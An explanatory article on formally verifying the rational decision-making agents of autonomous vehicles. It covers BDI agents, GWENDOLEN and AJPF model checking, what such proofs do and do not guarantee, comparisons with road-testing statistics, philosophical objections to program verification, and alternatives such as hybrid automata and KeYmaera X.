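# Proving that an autonomous vehicle's decision-making agent meets a formal requirement

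## Rational agents, layered vehicles and formal verification

An autonomous vehicle's software decides where to go and how to respond to obstacles, with no person at the controls. Some designers put the high-level choices in one program, called a rational agent, and leave sensing, steering and braking to other components. Formal verification uses mathematical proof or an exhaustive computer search to establish that a system satisfies a requirement written in logic. Engineers can verify the rational agent by itself, showing that every choice it could make, within a stated model of the information it receives, meets the requirement.

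### Three layers

Many unmanned aircraft, robots and satellites have a similar internal structure, which *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) divides into three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, made up of sensors, propulsion and the actuators that move things. Engineers test it in real surroundings. The middle layer is continuous control. A controller measures or estimates the machine's current state, uses a mathematical model of its motion to calculate a correction, sends the correction to the actuators, and repeats the process. It handles quantities that vary smoothly, such as speed and steering angle, and engineers study it with mathematical analysis and tests in simulation. The top layer holds the agent, which chooses between distinct options, such as which route to take or whether to continue or stop. The paper proposes formal verification for this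 layer.

In an unmanned aircraft, the control layer is the autopilot. Once the agent picks a destination, the autopilot can fly there on its own, and the agent has nothing to decide until the destination changes or something goes wrong.

When a car comes up behind a van parked across its lane, its cameras and radar detect the van, and perception software classifies it as a stationary obstacle, say 38.6 metres ahead. The control layer keeps the car centred in its lane and slows it as the gap closes. A component between the control layer and the agent turns the stream of measurements into yes-or-no facts: the lane is blocked, the next lane is clear. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) calls this component an abstraction engine. Each fact that reaches the agent in this way is a percept. From these two percepts, the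 agent selects a lane change and issues the command, but it does not compute a steering angle. The control layer works out a path and follows it, and the hardware turns the wheels. Meanwhile, the agent waits for information that the manoeuvre is complete or that another car has moved into the gap.

The agent uses very little of what the sensors measure. It rarely needs an exact distance, only whether the distance has crossed some threshold. It therefore makes its choices in a set of discrete situations, while the control layer deals with a continuous range of values.

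The designer decides where one layer ends and the next begins. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) divides a vehicle into low-level components and high-level components that decide which low-level ones to use and when. It lists navigation and obstacle avoidance as low-level functions, but its agent also has plans for both. This is consistent because "obstacle avoidance" can mean swerving round a van, which is a matter of control, or giving up on a road because a van blocks it, which is a matter for the agent. Readers of a claim about verified obstacle avoidance therefore have to find out which meaning it uses.

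Many autonomous systems have no separate decision-making agent. Designers have often built the decisions into one large control system or a neural network. Another tradition models the whole machine as a hybrid automaton, a set of discrete states each with its own equations for continuous motion. Researchers can verify some hybrid automata too, with different tools, but they can verify an agent separately only if the vehicle's builders made it a separate component.

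### What makes an agent rational

In computing, an agent is a program that makes its own decisions about what to do. A neural network that steers a car is an agent, and so is a complex control system, but Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that the reasons for what such systems do are often opaque. A rational agent chooses its actions for explicit reasons that people can inspect.

The usual way to build a rational agent is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings. Desires are its long-term goals, and programmers mostly call them "goals". Intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The terms come from human psychology, but a belief can be implemented as simply as a variable, a database entry or a logical expression. "The car believes that the lane is blocked" means that the program's store of beliefs contains the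 item "lane blocked". The item may be false, for instance because there was mud on a sensor.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, argue that an agent needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires, although some decision theorists have held that information and objectives are enough for making a choice. Their example is an air-traffic system that has to put arriving aircraft in order while the wind keeps changing. No single reading gives the whole wind field, so the system must store and update what it has learned, and that store is its beliefs. Its desires are its objectives, not all of which can be achieved together. The world also changes while the system is calculating or acting on a choice. Decision theory would have it recompute the choice after every change, which takes time, and the world may change again before it finishes. A conventional program runs to the end regardless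 and may complete a course of action that no longer makes sense. An intention is a record of the current choice, and keeping one lets the system stay with that choice and reconsider only when something significant happens. A car halfway into the next lane, for example, should reconsider if a motorcycle appears in the gap, but not if the measured distance to a van shifts by a few centimetres. Rao and Georgeff's solution assumes that the system can recognise a significant change at once, which is difficult for the layers below the agent to support on a road.

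Designers also decide how firmly an agent should hold to an intention. Rao and Georgeff describe three kinds of agent. A blindly committed agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops commitments accordingly. An open-minded agent will also drop commitments when its desires change.

What connects beliefs and goals to action is a library of plans, written in advance by a programmer. In the notation that Fisher, Dennis and Webster use, two plans for the blocked lane might look like this:

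```
Goal(reach_destination) : Belief(lane_blocked),
                          Belief(next_lane_clear)
    <- Action(change_lane).

Goal(reach_destination) : Belief(lane_blocked),
                          Belief(not next_lane_clear)
    <- Action(stop),
       Goal(find_other_route).
```

Under the first plan, if the agent has the goal of reaching its destination and believes that its lane is blocked and the next one is clear, it changes lane. Under the second plan, it stops and takes on a new goal. Anyone who later wants to know why the car stopped can check the conditions of the plan the agent selected.

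GWENDOLEN is a BDI language designed so that researchers can verify programs written in it. It runs plans in a fixed cycle, which Dennis and Farwer defined in *Gwendolen* (2008). The interpreter selects an intention, collects the plans that apply to it, picks one, executes the next step, takes in new percepts, reads any messages and begins again. Unless the programmer overrides the rule, it picks the first applicable plan on the list, so the order of the plans can determine what the vehicle does. Each new percept starts a small intention to update the beliefs instead of going straight into the belief store, so the programmer can add a check on, for example, the sensor's reliability.

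A reactive component responds directly to a trigger, without reasoning about a goal, which makes it faster than a rational agent. An emergency brake that fires whenever the gap falls below some limit is one example. Fernandes and colleagues observe that practical systems commonly combine the two, using reactive components for fast interaction and a rational agent for high-level decisions.

A neural network trained to drive from camera images might get round the van, but its "reason" for doing so lies in a very large number of numerical weights, where an engineer cannot simply look up "lane blocked". Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, therefore confine networks to narrower jobs such as classifying camera images, and give the executive decisions to a BDI agent. In their example, a rover patrolling a nuclear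 waste store abandons its route to one waypoint because of an obstacle and heads for another. The stored belief about the obstacle and the rule against collisions explain the change to the operator. This is a design proposal, which they had yet to implement. A readable explanation also doesn't guarantee a good decision. If a programmer left `next_lane_clear` out of the first plan above, the agent's reasons would still be readable, but it would drive into other cars.

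### Three kinds of formal verification

Formal verification needs a requirement, usually written φ, that is expressed in a logic with an exact meaning. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three ways to establish that a system satisfies φ.

In deductive verification, an engineer describes the system as a logical formula, ψ<sub>S</sub>, and proves that the requirement, φ, follows from it: ⊢ ψ<sub>S</sub> ⇒ φ. Such a proof can be very general, but it usually takes highly skilled people a long time, even with software to help.

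In model checking, an engineer builds an executable model M of the system with a finite number of states, and a tool automatically checks whether the requirement φ holds in every execution of the model (written M ⊨ φ). If an execution breaks the requirement, the tool returns it as a counterexample. The result applies only to the model, so someone still has to argue that the real program matches it.

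Program model checking applies the same exhaustive search to the program's own code. Java PathFinder does this for Java programs by running them on a modified virtual machine that can return to any point where execution could have gone differently and try the alternative. This avoids the risk of errors in a separate model of the program, but the search is typically much slower. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends the tool to BDI agents.

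### "Always" and "eventually"

A requirement on a driving program usually involves time, so researchers express it in temporal logic. The usual kind treats time as a sequence of separate moments, like the counting numbers, and adds operators that range over those moments.

The operator □ means "at every moment from now on", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". For example, the formula □¬(moving ∧ doors_open) means that a lift never moves with its doors open.

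The operator ◇ means "at some moment, now or later". For example, ◇lift_arrives means that the lift will come, but it sets no deadline.

Either operator can define the other, since "always φ" is the same as "never not φ", or □φ = ¬◇¬φ. They can also be combined, as in □(button_pressed ⇒ ◇lift_arrives), which means that whenever someone presses the button, the lift comes at that moment or later. This is closer to what a building manager wants than either operator gives alone.

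A single moment with the lift moving and its doors open refutes the □ formula, but refuting ◇lift_arrives takes a whole execution in which the lift never comes. If that execution is endless and the number of different states is finite, it must revisit a state, so a counterexample to an "eventually" formula can take the form of a loop.

When a program model checker evaluates these formulas, a moment is one state of the running program, not a fixed length of time. So ◇ alone cannot express a requirement that the car brake within half a second. For agents, researchers add operators for beliefs, desires and intentions.

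### Where the approach came from

BDI began in philosophy with Michael Bratman's account of human planning, published as a book in 1987. Rao and Georgeff developed it into a family of logics and into working software, including OASIS, an air-traffic system under test at Sydney airport in 1995. The theory and the software did not fit together well, which Rao (1996) attributed mainly to the complexity of proving or model checking anything in such expressive logics. Working systems therefore used beliefs, desires and intentions only as data structures. He proposed AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language whose programs have an exact formal meaning, and most later agent languages descend from it.

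An exact meaning makes it possible to model check an agent program. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) defined a variant, AgentSpeak(F), and showed how to translate its programs into the input language of Spin, an existing model checker. Around 2008, groups at Liverpool and Durham began checking agent programs directly rather than translations of them. They built a toolkit of Java classes for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions, so that they could encode these notions for the checker once and reuse them for many agent languages. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues reported experiments with AJPF, which incorporates the toolkit. GWENDOLEN started as the test language for this work. Dennis and Farwer wrote at the time that they did not intend it for actual programming, but by 2013 the Liverpool researchers were using it to program and verify agents for search-and-rescue robots, satellites and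 unmanned aircraft.

Later work turned to road vehicles. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) covers vehicles that travel in convoy, each with an agent that takes over some of the human driver's decisions. More recent papers address traffic law. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes deriving BDI agents from formal models of traffic rules and then verifying them against those rules. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) gives logical versions of the British Highway Code's rules on junctions, meant for both people and driving agents to use.

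The 2017 paper by Fernandes and colleagues, three authors from a Brazilian university and Fisher from Liverpool, belongs to the same line of work. They programmed a GWENDOLEN agent that acts as a taxi in a simulated town, laid out as a square grid, and checked its plans with AJPF. In the introduction, they write that engineers could apply formal verification to many layers of an autonomous vehicle, and that they use it primarily to prove that the central rational agent makes the correct decisions. They add that these are first results and do not yet address real-world interactions.

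## What the proof guarantees and why it is a strong commitment

When a model checker proves that an agent "makes the correct decisions", it establishes only that a given formula holds in every execution of a given program, under a given model of its inputs. Any part of that claim can be wrong while the rest is right, as even a very small agent can show.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, describe a GWENDOLEN agent that supervises a four-wheeled robot meant for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and the agent's job is to stop it if an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. The agent has a single plan:

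```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

When the percept `too_close` arrives, the agent issues the command `stop_moving` and adds `stopped` to its beliefs. Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to verify the formula

□(B too_close ⇒ ◇B stopped)

where B means "the agent believes". In words, whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it believes at that moment or later that it has stopped.

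### What each part of the claim covers

An execution is a sequence of program states, beginning with the agent's initial beliefs and plans. "Every execution" means that AJPF followed each one to its end or until it reached a state AJPF had already examined. Dennis and colleagues note that this requires a finite number of different states, even if the program can run forever. If the search runs out of memory before it finishes, the engineer knows only that AJPF found no violation in the part it covered.

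"This program" means the code that the checker actually ran. The robot runs the same GWENDOLEN plan, but the code around it is different. On the robot, Java code reads scans from a LiDAR, a laser range-finder, and creates the percept `too_close` when the shortest distance falls below 0.05 metres. For the verification, Benjumea and colleagues replaced this code with a simpler stand-in. If someone had typed 0.005 instead of 0.05 in the robot's Java code, the proof would still hold and the robot would stop too late. Another component, written in Python, blocks the navigation software's speed commands when the agent asks for a stop. They verified its logic with a tool called Dafny after rewriting it in Dafny's language, so the result applies to the Dafny version and someone still has to compare that version with the Python.

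The model of the program's inputs stands in for the real environment. Dennis and colleagues recommend working out which percepts the program can receive and having the checker try every combination of them. The resulting model over-approximates the real environment because it includes combinations that could never occur. An impossible combination causes a false alarm at worst, but a missing one is more serious because the checker reports success without examining how the agent responds to it.

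The code extract that Benjumea and colleagues print from their stand-in shows how easy this would be to overlook. At each step it randomly supplies or omits the percept `stopped`, but it never supplies `too_close`. `too_close` may well come from elsewhere in the code, which is public. If it doesn't, the agent never believes that it is too close, and the formula holds without the plan ever running.

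The written safety requirement was that the robot must stop immediately. AJPF cannot express explicit times, so the formula uses "eventually" instead, a limitation that Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that waited an hour would satisfy the formula. The formula is also about the agent's belief that it has stopped, and the plan itself adds that belief straight after issuing the command. If the stop signal never reached the wheels, the agent would believe that it had stopped and the formula would hold, but the robot would keep moving.

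The proof is still useful because it rules out an agent that receives the warning and does nothing, a mistake that could easily occur in a larger agent with many competing plans. But saying "we verified that the robot stops" would greatly overstate what the check established.

### A claim with no error rate

Fernandes and colleagues call it "quite a strong commitment" to prove that a system matches a formal requirement. They do not expand on the phrase, but it is fair because a single bad execution refutes the claim, however unlikely that execution is. A developer cannot defend the claim by saying that the problem would arise only once in ten million journeys, because the claim makes no exception for rare failures.

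Before the check can start, the developer also has to decide what the formula should require, including what counts as a clear lane and whether "eventually" is good enough. A safety driver watching a test can instead judge afterwards whether a lane change was reasonable. If the checker returns a counterexample, changing the formula may be sensible, but the developer is then making a different claim and should say so.

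Testing leads to a different sort of claim, about rates. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of covering n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a fleet's true rate is below the human one, n must be so large that a fleet with exactly the human rate would get through without a death only 5% of the time:

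(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, with F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a death. If one person died, the developer could still make the claim, but the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles in total. A proof does not allow for such exceptions. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below some limit, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and record about 96 deaths.

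Readers can also use the formula to turn a company's reported mileage into an upper limit on its death rate. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3 deaths per 100 million miles. That limit is nearly three times the human rate, so the mileage does not yet show that the fleet is as safe as human drivers. Comparing rates of more common events takes much less driving. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate.

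Road testing has the great advantage of testing the whole vehicle at once, including the sensors, the brakes and the agent, among other drivers. A proof about the agent cannot show how many people the car will kill, but it is better than road testing at finding rare combinations of events. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that an experienced motorist can drive an ordinary car for a short while and predict how it will cope with a steep hill or bad weather. Software does not allow that kind of prediction, because it can work perfectly until one exact set of circumstances arises. If an agent goes wrong only when three particular percepts arrive in a particular order, 275 million miles of driving might never produce that order. An exhaustive search will find it if the model of the inputs includes it.

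### What has to be trusted

The result also depends on software and hardware that the proof does not cover. During the check, a GWENDOLEN agent runs in an interpreter, which runs on Java PathFinder's modified virtual machine. In a vehicle, the interpreter would normally run on an ordinary Java virtual machine, with an operating system and a processor underneath.

| Component | What an error in it could do |
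|---|---|
| Model checker | Skip an execution or misjudge the formula, and report success |
| GWENDOLEN interpreter | Give "believes" a different meaning from the one the engineer intended |
| Java compiler | Turn correct source code into wrong instructions |
| Java virtual machine in the vehicle | Run the program differently from the checker's virtual machine |
| Operating system and communication software | Delay, lose or reorder percepts and commands |
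| Processor and memory | Corrupt a stored belief |

The checker runs the real interpreter rather than a model of it, which makes interpreter bugs less of a concern. If a bug made the agent pick the wrong plan, that choice would show up in the search. The exception is the code that decides whether the agent believes something. Dennis and colleagues define "the agent believes f" as true when f follows from the agent's beliefs according to the programming language's own implementation. The agent and the checker therefore use the same code, and a bug in it could give both the same wrong answer.

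Paulson writes that developers have to deal with every assumption of this kind, though not necessarily by formal verification. He asked a colleague, Gerwin Klein, what there was left to test in seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions are all formally verified. Klein's fairly long list included code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, speed and timing, and how well the kernel works with other software. The team also tests verified code to confirm that its interface is what people wanted. Paulson mentions that the bugs researchers found in CompCert, a C compiler, were in its unverified parts. He thinks the evidence suggests that bugs do not turn up in verified code.

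If he is right, engineers should look for problems mainly at the boundaries of what they have verified. When the verified part is an agent, most of the system around it has not been verified. Benjumea and colleagues state that their operating system, the Docker container software they used, and the middleware that carries messages between the robot's components had not been formally verified to functional safety standards.

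### Can a proof be about a machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that program verification is impossible in principle. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) recounts the argument and the angry correspondence that followed. Fetzer was attacking the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's view that people can in principle work out every consequence of running a program from its text by deduction alone. Fetzer replied that a running program is part of a physical machine. People can prove things conclusively about abstract objects such as algorithms, but what they know about a physical machine comes from experience and is never certain. So he thought nobody could guarantee how a program would perform, and that there was little to gain from trying.

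Some of the replies Barwise reports conceded part of this. Bevier, Smith and Young agreed that verification belongs with the physical sciences, and said its purpose is to make highly accurate predictions about running programs. They argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like the mathematical function it implements that the difference hardly matters. Dobson and Randell, whom the journal's editor had invited to put the dispute in perspective, said that supporters of verification had oversold it and that Fetzer had asked too much of a proof. In their view, a proof only gives people evidence that a program will run correctly, by ruling out certain kinds of error.

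Barwise answers that verification is applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge is also proving things about a model, and the result is useful if the model fits the bridge. Barwise calls confusing a model with the thing it represents the "Fallacy of Identification." He thinks people who work on program verification sometimes make this mistake, whereas Fetzer keeps the two apart, at least where computers are concerned. But Barwise thinks models of programs and computers are better than most, since people built the machines and know how they work. Fetzer wrote in a later online exchange that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which leaves much less for them to disagree about.

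A trivial example also refutes the claim that verification is impossible in principle. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, observes that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", proving that the program meets it takes one step, though the proof has no practical value. Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against people who think verification lets them give up testing altogether. That seems right for ordinary computers.

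Part of the argument still applies to vehicles. Bevier, Smith and Young relied on the gap between a logic gate and its mathematical description being tiny. The gap between the percept `next_lane_clear` and the actual lane is much wider, because a camera, a trained classifier and a threshold come in between, and each makes mistakes. Ladkin discusses a related argument by Brian Cantwell Smith, that verification shows nothing about how a model relates to the real world, and that there is no theory of this relationship. An agent's beliefs are a model of the road in this sense.

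### Who checks the proof?

In an earlier and different attack, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after others have read the proof, explained it in their own words, generalised it and used it, not because someone has written down a chain of logical steps. This process exposes mistakes, sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In another of their examples, an American group and a Japanese group published contradictory results about the same topological object, and neither could find an error in the other's calculations. The Japanese group withdrew to reconsider only when a third group produced another proof that agreed with the Americans.

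De Millo and colleagues thought that program proofs could never go through the social process by which mathematicians come to trust a proof, because program proofs are long and dull and people don't discuss them with colleagues. They wrote that "verifications are not messages", so people can only believe them blindly or not at all.

The Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (November 1979) printed readers' letters about the paper, most of them delighted. Harvey Abramson asked why anybody should believe an automatic verifier that was applied to itself and answered "verified". Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, wrote that the expensive mistakes were in specifications, and that no proof could catch them because the program did what its specification required. One opponent rejected the idea that a theorem's correctness is a matter for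 "a general election". The same writer conceded that false theorems will get published, but thought this a poor reason not to prove things as well as one can, and compared programmers who could only test to geometers before Euclid, trying out a theorem on a few diagrams.

Forty years later, Ladkin reread the 1979 article and found it largely accurate about how mathematical proofs differ from the proofs that program verification needs. He added that Leslie Lamport had noticed the same difference in the 1980s but drawn a different conclusion. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that people develop proofs and programs socially, but see no conflict between this and formal verification.

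De Millo and colleagues' point that nobody reads the proof holds here. AJPF's search may pass through a huge number of states, and no reviewer will go through them. Reviewers can, however, read the program, the formula and the model of the inputs. In the robot example these are a single plan, a one-line formula and a short piece of Java, and anyone who reads the Java can ask where `too_close` comes from. When the check fails, the counterexample is a particular sequence of events that two engineers can discuss, so it is a message in De Millo and colleagues' sense.

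The objection applies more strongly to the checker itself. People come to trust a tool partly because many others have used it and reported its faults. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that GWENDOLEN has relatively few users, and they relied on the research group behind the language for support. An error in the tool might go unnoticed for longer than one in a popular compiler.

### Deliberate and accidental harm

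For most systems, a safety requirement has the form □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Nobody can prove this of a car by checking its agent, since a lorry might hit it from behind. Dennis and colleagues therefore put the requirement in terms of belief, as □B¬bad. The 2013 article *Verifying autonomous systems* adds a rule about choices:

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

Here I means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. Engineers can prove this only about a rational agent, a program whose beliefs and intentions they can inspect.

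AJPF cannot check the rule exactly as written. In its requirement language, B applies only to a single simple fact, so it cannot contain an "if" or a ◇. The programmer has to supply a fact that stands in for the prediction, such as `unsafe(change_lane)`, and a way for the agent to arrive at it. The agent can therefore knowingly do wrong only in ways that the programmer thought to represent.

Dennis and colleagues explain □B¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but strictly that would be □¬B bad. The two differ when the agent has no information. A car that has not detected a motorcycle does not believe one is there, but it may not believe the road is free of motorcycles either. AJPF's language can directly express the weaker property, □¬B bad, and an agent can satisfy it through ignorance alone.

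Fisher, Dennis and Webster use an agent's beliefs to separate deliberate from accidental harm. If the agent knew about a danger and went ahead, the harm was deliberate. If its beliefs were not accurate enough, they call the agent "innocent". They concentrate on deliberate harm for two reasons. First, no model of the real world is ever precise, so nobody can say for certain what an action will lead to. Second, we regard people as behaving safely if they took account of all the information they had and competently made the safest decision they could. By this standard, a rescue robot that leaves a building because its sensors missed a survivor under the rubble has done nothing wrong.

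The distinction works well for programming errors. If the plan for changing lanes lacks the condition `next_lane_clear`, there is an execution in which the agent believes that the next lane is occupied and moves into it anyway. The checker returns this execution, and the programmer can repair the plan.

Even with the condition restored, the car can still crash if mud covers its side camera. The perception software detects nothing, the abstraction engine reports `next_lane_clear`, and the car hits a motorcyclist. The agent's decision-making is not at fault, and the proof is still correct. Investigators could at least use the record of the agent's beliefs to see that they should examine the camera rather than the plans.

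Poor sensors make the guarantee easier to satisfy. If the manufacturer removes the side camera and has the abstraction engine report the lane as clear by default, the agent will hardly ever believe that the lane is occupied, so it will have fewer chances to do harm knowingly. An agent with no sensors would pass, because it could never knowingly endanger anyone. A buyer therefore cannot compare two cars by asking whether each agent has been proved never to choose an action it believes is dangerous.

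Fisher, Dennis and Webster explicitly divide the problem into whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, which their method covers, and how accurate those beliefs are, which they leave to a separate analysis. Their comparison with people is less convincing. A driver who sets off with a filthy windscreen is to blame for what happens next, because a competent driver notices when they cannot see. An agent that receives no information about the state of its camera can't notice, so it meets the human standard too easily. The responsibility lies with whoever decided what information the agent would receive.

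Designers can bring some of these cases back within the proof. The abstraction engine could also supply a percept `side_camera_blocked`, and report the lane as clear only when a working sensor has checked it. The engineer could then require that the agent never start a lane change while it believes the camera is blocked. The checker can rule out such a lane change because the agent would be choosing it knowingly. This only works for faults that the car can detect, and other faults require further assumptions about the sensors.

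Those assumptions have to be supported with measurements. Benjumea and colleagues moved cones and barrels into their robot's path in a laboratory, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. This supports the link from detection to stopping, but it does not measure how often the LiDAR misses obstacles. The arithmetic for road deaths also applies to such error rates, with more manageable numbers. To show at 95% confidence that the car reports an occupied lane as clear less than once in 10,000 checks, a developer needs about 30,000 checks of occupied lanes without a mistake. The checks have to be independent, so 30,000 consecutive frames from the same camera on the same afternoon would not be enough.

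## Choosing the layer to verify

A car in traffic is too complicated to prove much about as a whole, so an engineer who wants a proof has to choose a part. Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues choose the decision-making agent. Other researchers prove things about the car's motion, check its planned path while it drives, or analyse the neural networks inside it. Each of these approaches can guarantee something that a proof about the agent cannot, and some also work on vehicles that have no separate agent.

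### The case for the agent

In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that verifying the agent is feasible because it acts on thresholds instead of exact sensor readings. An agent with ten yes-or-no percepts can receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations at any moment, and a computer can try every one. Thirty percepts give about a billion combinations, so the argument works best when designers keep the list short. An agent that can keep adding new beliefs or goals without limit has infinitely many possible states, however simple its inputs are.

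The agent also makes the choices people are most likely to question afterwards, such as whether to overtake, wait or turn back. Dennis and colleagues add that in many of the systems they are interested in, engineers already trust the control system and mainly want to know whether the agent will behave as they would expect a human operator to. That is plausible for aircraft, which have used autopilots for decades, but less so for a new type of car.

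Another argument comes from certification. Safety cases for aircraft usually assume that the pilot, given the right information and controls, will act to keep the aircraft safe. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe this as assuming that the human is benevolent, and say that safety analyses rarely go any further. When a program replaces the pilot, engineers have no grounds for the same assumption, but they can examine the program's choices in far more detail than a pilot's. This is the most persuasive of the arguments, because tests of the engines or the autopilot would not show whether the program will choose to keep the aircraft safe. But airlines also rely on pilots having passed eyesight tests and flying exams, and a proof about an agent's choices does not replace those.

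Engineers can keep their established methods for the other two layers. They can use equations to check whether a controller will settle on the intended path, and simulations to cover conditions that the equations leave out. Problems such as mud on a lens or a corroded connector require physical tests.

### The whole vehicle as a hybrid automaton

Dennis and colleagues think nobody can exhaustively verify every aspect of an autonomous system together with its environment. A coarse model of the world may be very far from the real one, while a detailed model quickly becomes too complicated to check. Proving that a car never hits anything also requires models of the tyres, the road surface and the other drivers, and they worry that each model contains assumptions that the people who rely on the result, or even the modellers, may not see.

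Researchers who want to model the decisions and the motion together have traditionally used hybrid automata. An ordinary automaton is a set of states with transitions between them. A hybrid automaton also has variables that change continuously while it stays in a state. A flow condition is an equation for how they change. If a state's invariant condition becomes false, the automaton must move to another state. A jump condition sets the variables' values at the start of the next state.

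Suppose a car is d metres from a parked van and approaching it at v metres per second. The distance changes at rate d′ and the speed at rate v′.

| State | Flow condition | Invariant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | d′ = −v, v′ = 0 | d ≥ 40 |
| Brake | d′ = −v, v′ = −5 | v ≥ 0 |

When the gap shrinks to 40 metres, the automaton moves from "cruise" to "brake", and the jump condition leaves d and v unchanged. To check the automaton, a tool starts from a range of values and calculates every value the variables could reach in each state. If the car is travelling at 10 to 18 metres per second when it starts braking, it needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is between 10 and 32.4 metres. It therefore stops at least 7.6 metres short of the van.

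Dennis and colleagues list four difficulties with this approach for systems that make complicated decisions, and even this small example runs into them.

Part of an automaton is hard to check separately, because what can happen in one state depends on the values with which the car enters it, and those depend on the earlier states. If someone changes the cruising rules so that the car can arrive at 21 metres per second, it will need 44.1 metres to stop and will hit the van, even though the "brake" state is unchanged. A tool generally has to explore the whole automaton to find the entry values, so engineers can reuse little of the old result after a change.

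The automatic methods also work only on restricted classes of automata. Tools most often use linear hybrid automata, whose flow conditions may contain rates of change but not the variables themselves. The equation d′ = −v breaks this rule because v is a variable. An engineer could replace it with the bounds −18 ≤ d′ ≤ 0, but the model would then allow the car to keep moving at 18 metres per second for the whole 3.6 seconds of braking. The car would cover 64.8 metres, so the tool would report a crash that could never happen.

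The engineer can remove this false alarm by splitting "brake" into several states, each covering a narrower band of speeds with tighter bounds. With n equal bands, the longest stopping distance in the model is 32.4 × (1 + 1/n) metres, so bringing it below 40 metres takes five states just to describe a car braking in a straight line. Decisions add further states. Linear hybrid automata only allow conditions joined by "and", so a rule containing "or" needs extra transitions, and a chain of reasoning becomes a series of states in which the car's motion is the same. The tool then creates another state for each region of values it has to distinguish. Dennis and colleagues report that two of the main tools, HyTech and PHAVer, scale badly as a result.

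Their last objection is that a hybrid automaton describes the computer and the world together, so programmers cannot install it in a car. Engineers who check the automaton must then argue that the car's software matches it, whereas AJPF runs the agent's own code.

These criticisms are fair, although the critics have an alternative to offer. Some of them apply less to newer or more flexible methods. PHAVer, for example, can check the physical system with a simplified version of the software, and then check the software with a simplified version of the physical system. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is substantially similar, since they check the real software with a simplified world. The restriction to linear automata does not apply to theorem proving, where a person guides the proof, so an algorithm does not have to find it unaided.

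### Proving that two cars never touch

André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic, which is used to reason about programs that include continuous motion. He also developed software for building proofs in it, whose current version is KeYmaera X. In this logic, [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α, which can contain differential equations like those in the table.

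Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, used it to study one car following another in a single lane. They proved that the cars never collide, however long the journey, provided the rear car's controller makes a particular check before choosing an acceleration. The check compares where the two cars would stop in the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as any car can and the rear car's brakes deliver only their guaranteed minimum.

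With numbers chosen for illustration, suppose that both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, that the front car might brake at 8 m/s² and that the rear car can always manage 5 m/s². The front car would stop in 30²/(2 × 8) = 56.25 metres and the rear car in 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres. If the controller might not run again for half a second, the rear car covers another 15 metres before it starts to brake. To hold its speed safely, it therefore needs a gap of more than

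90 + 15 − 56.25 = 48.75 metres.

If the vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² for that half second, it covers 15.25 metres and then needs 96.1 metres to stop from its new speed of 31 metres per second. The gap then has to be more than 55.1 metres, so at 52 metres the controller may hold its speed but not accelerate. If its choice fails the check, it has to brake. The proof uses letters instead of these numbers, so it holds for any values within the stated bounds, and the reaction time and braking force can vary during the journey.

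Verifying an agent could not produce this result. Such a proof might establish that the agent never accelerates when it believes the gap is too short, but someone has to work out separately what "too short" means. The example also shows that a fixed distance would be a poor threshold for the percept, because the safe gap depends on both cars' speeds and on what the rear car is about to do.

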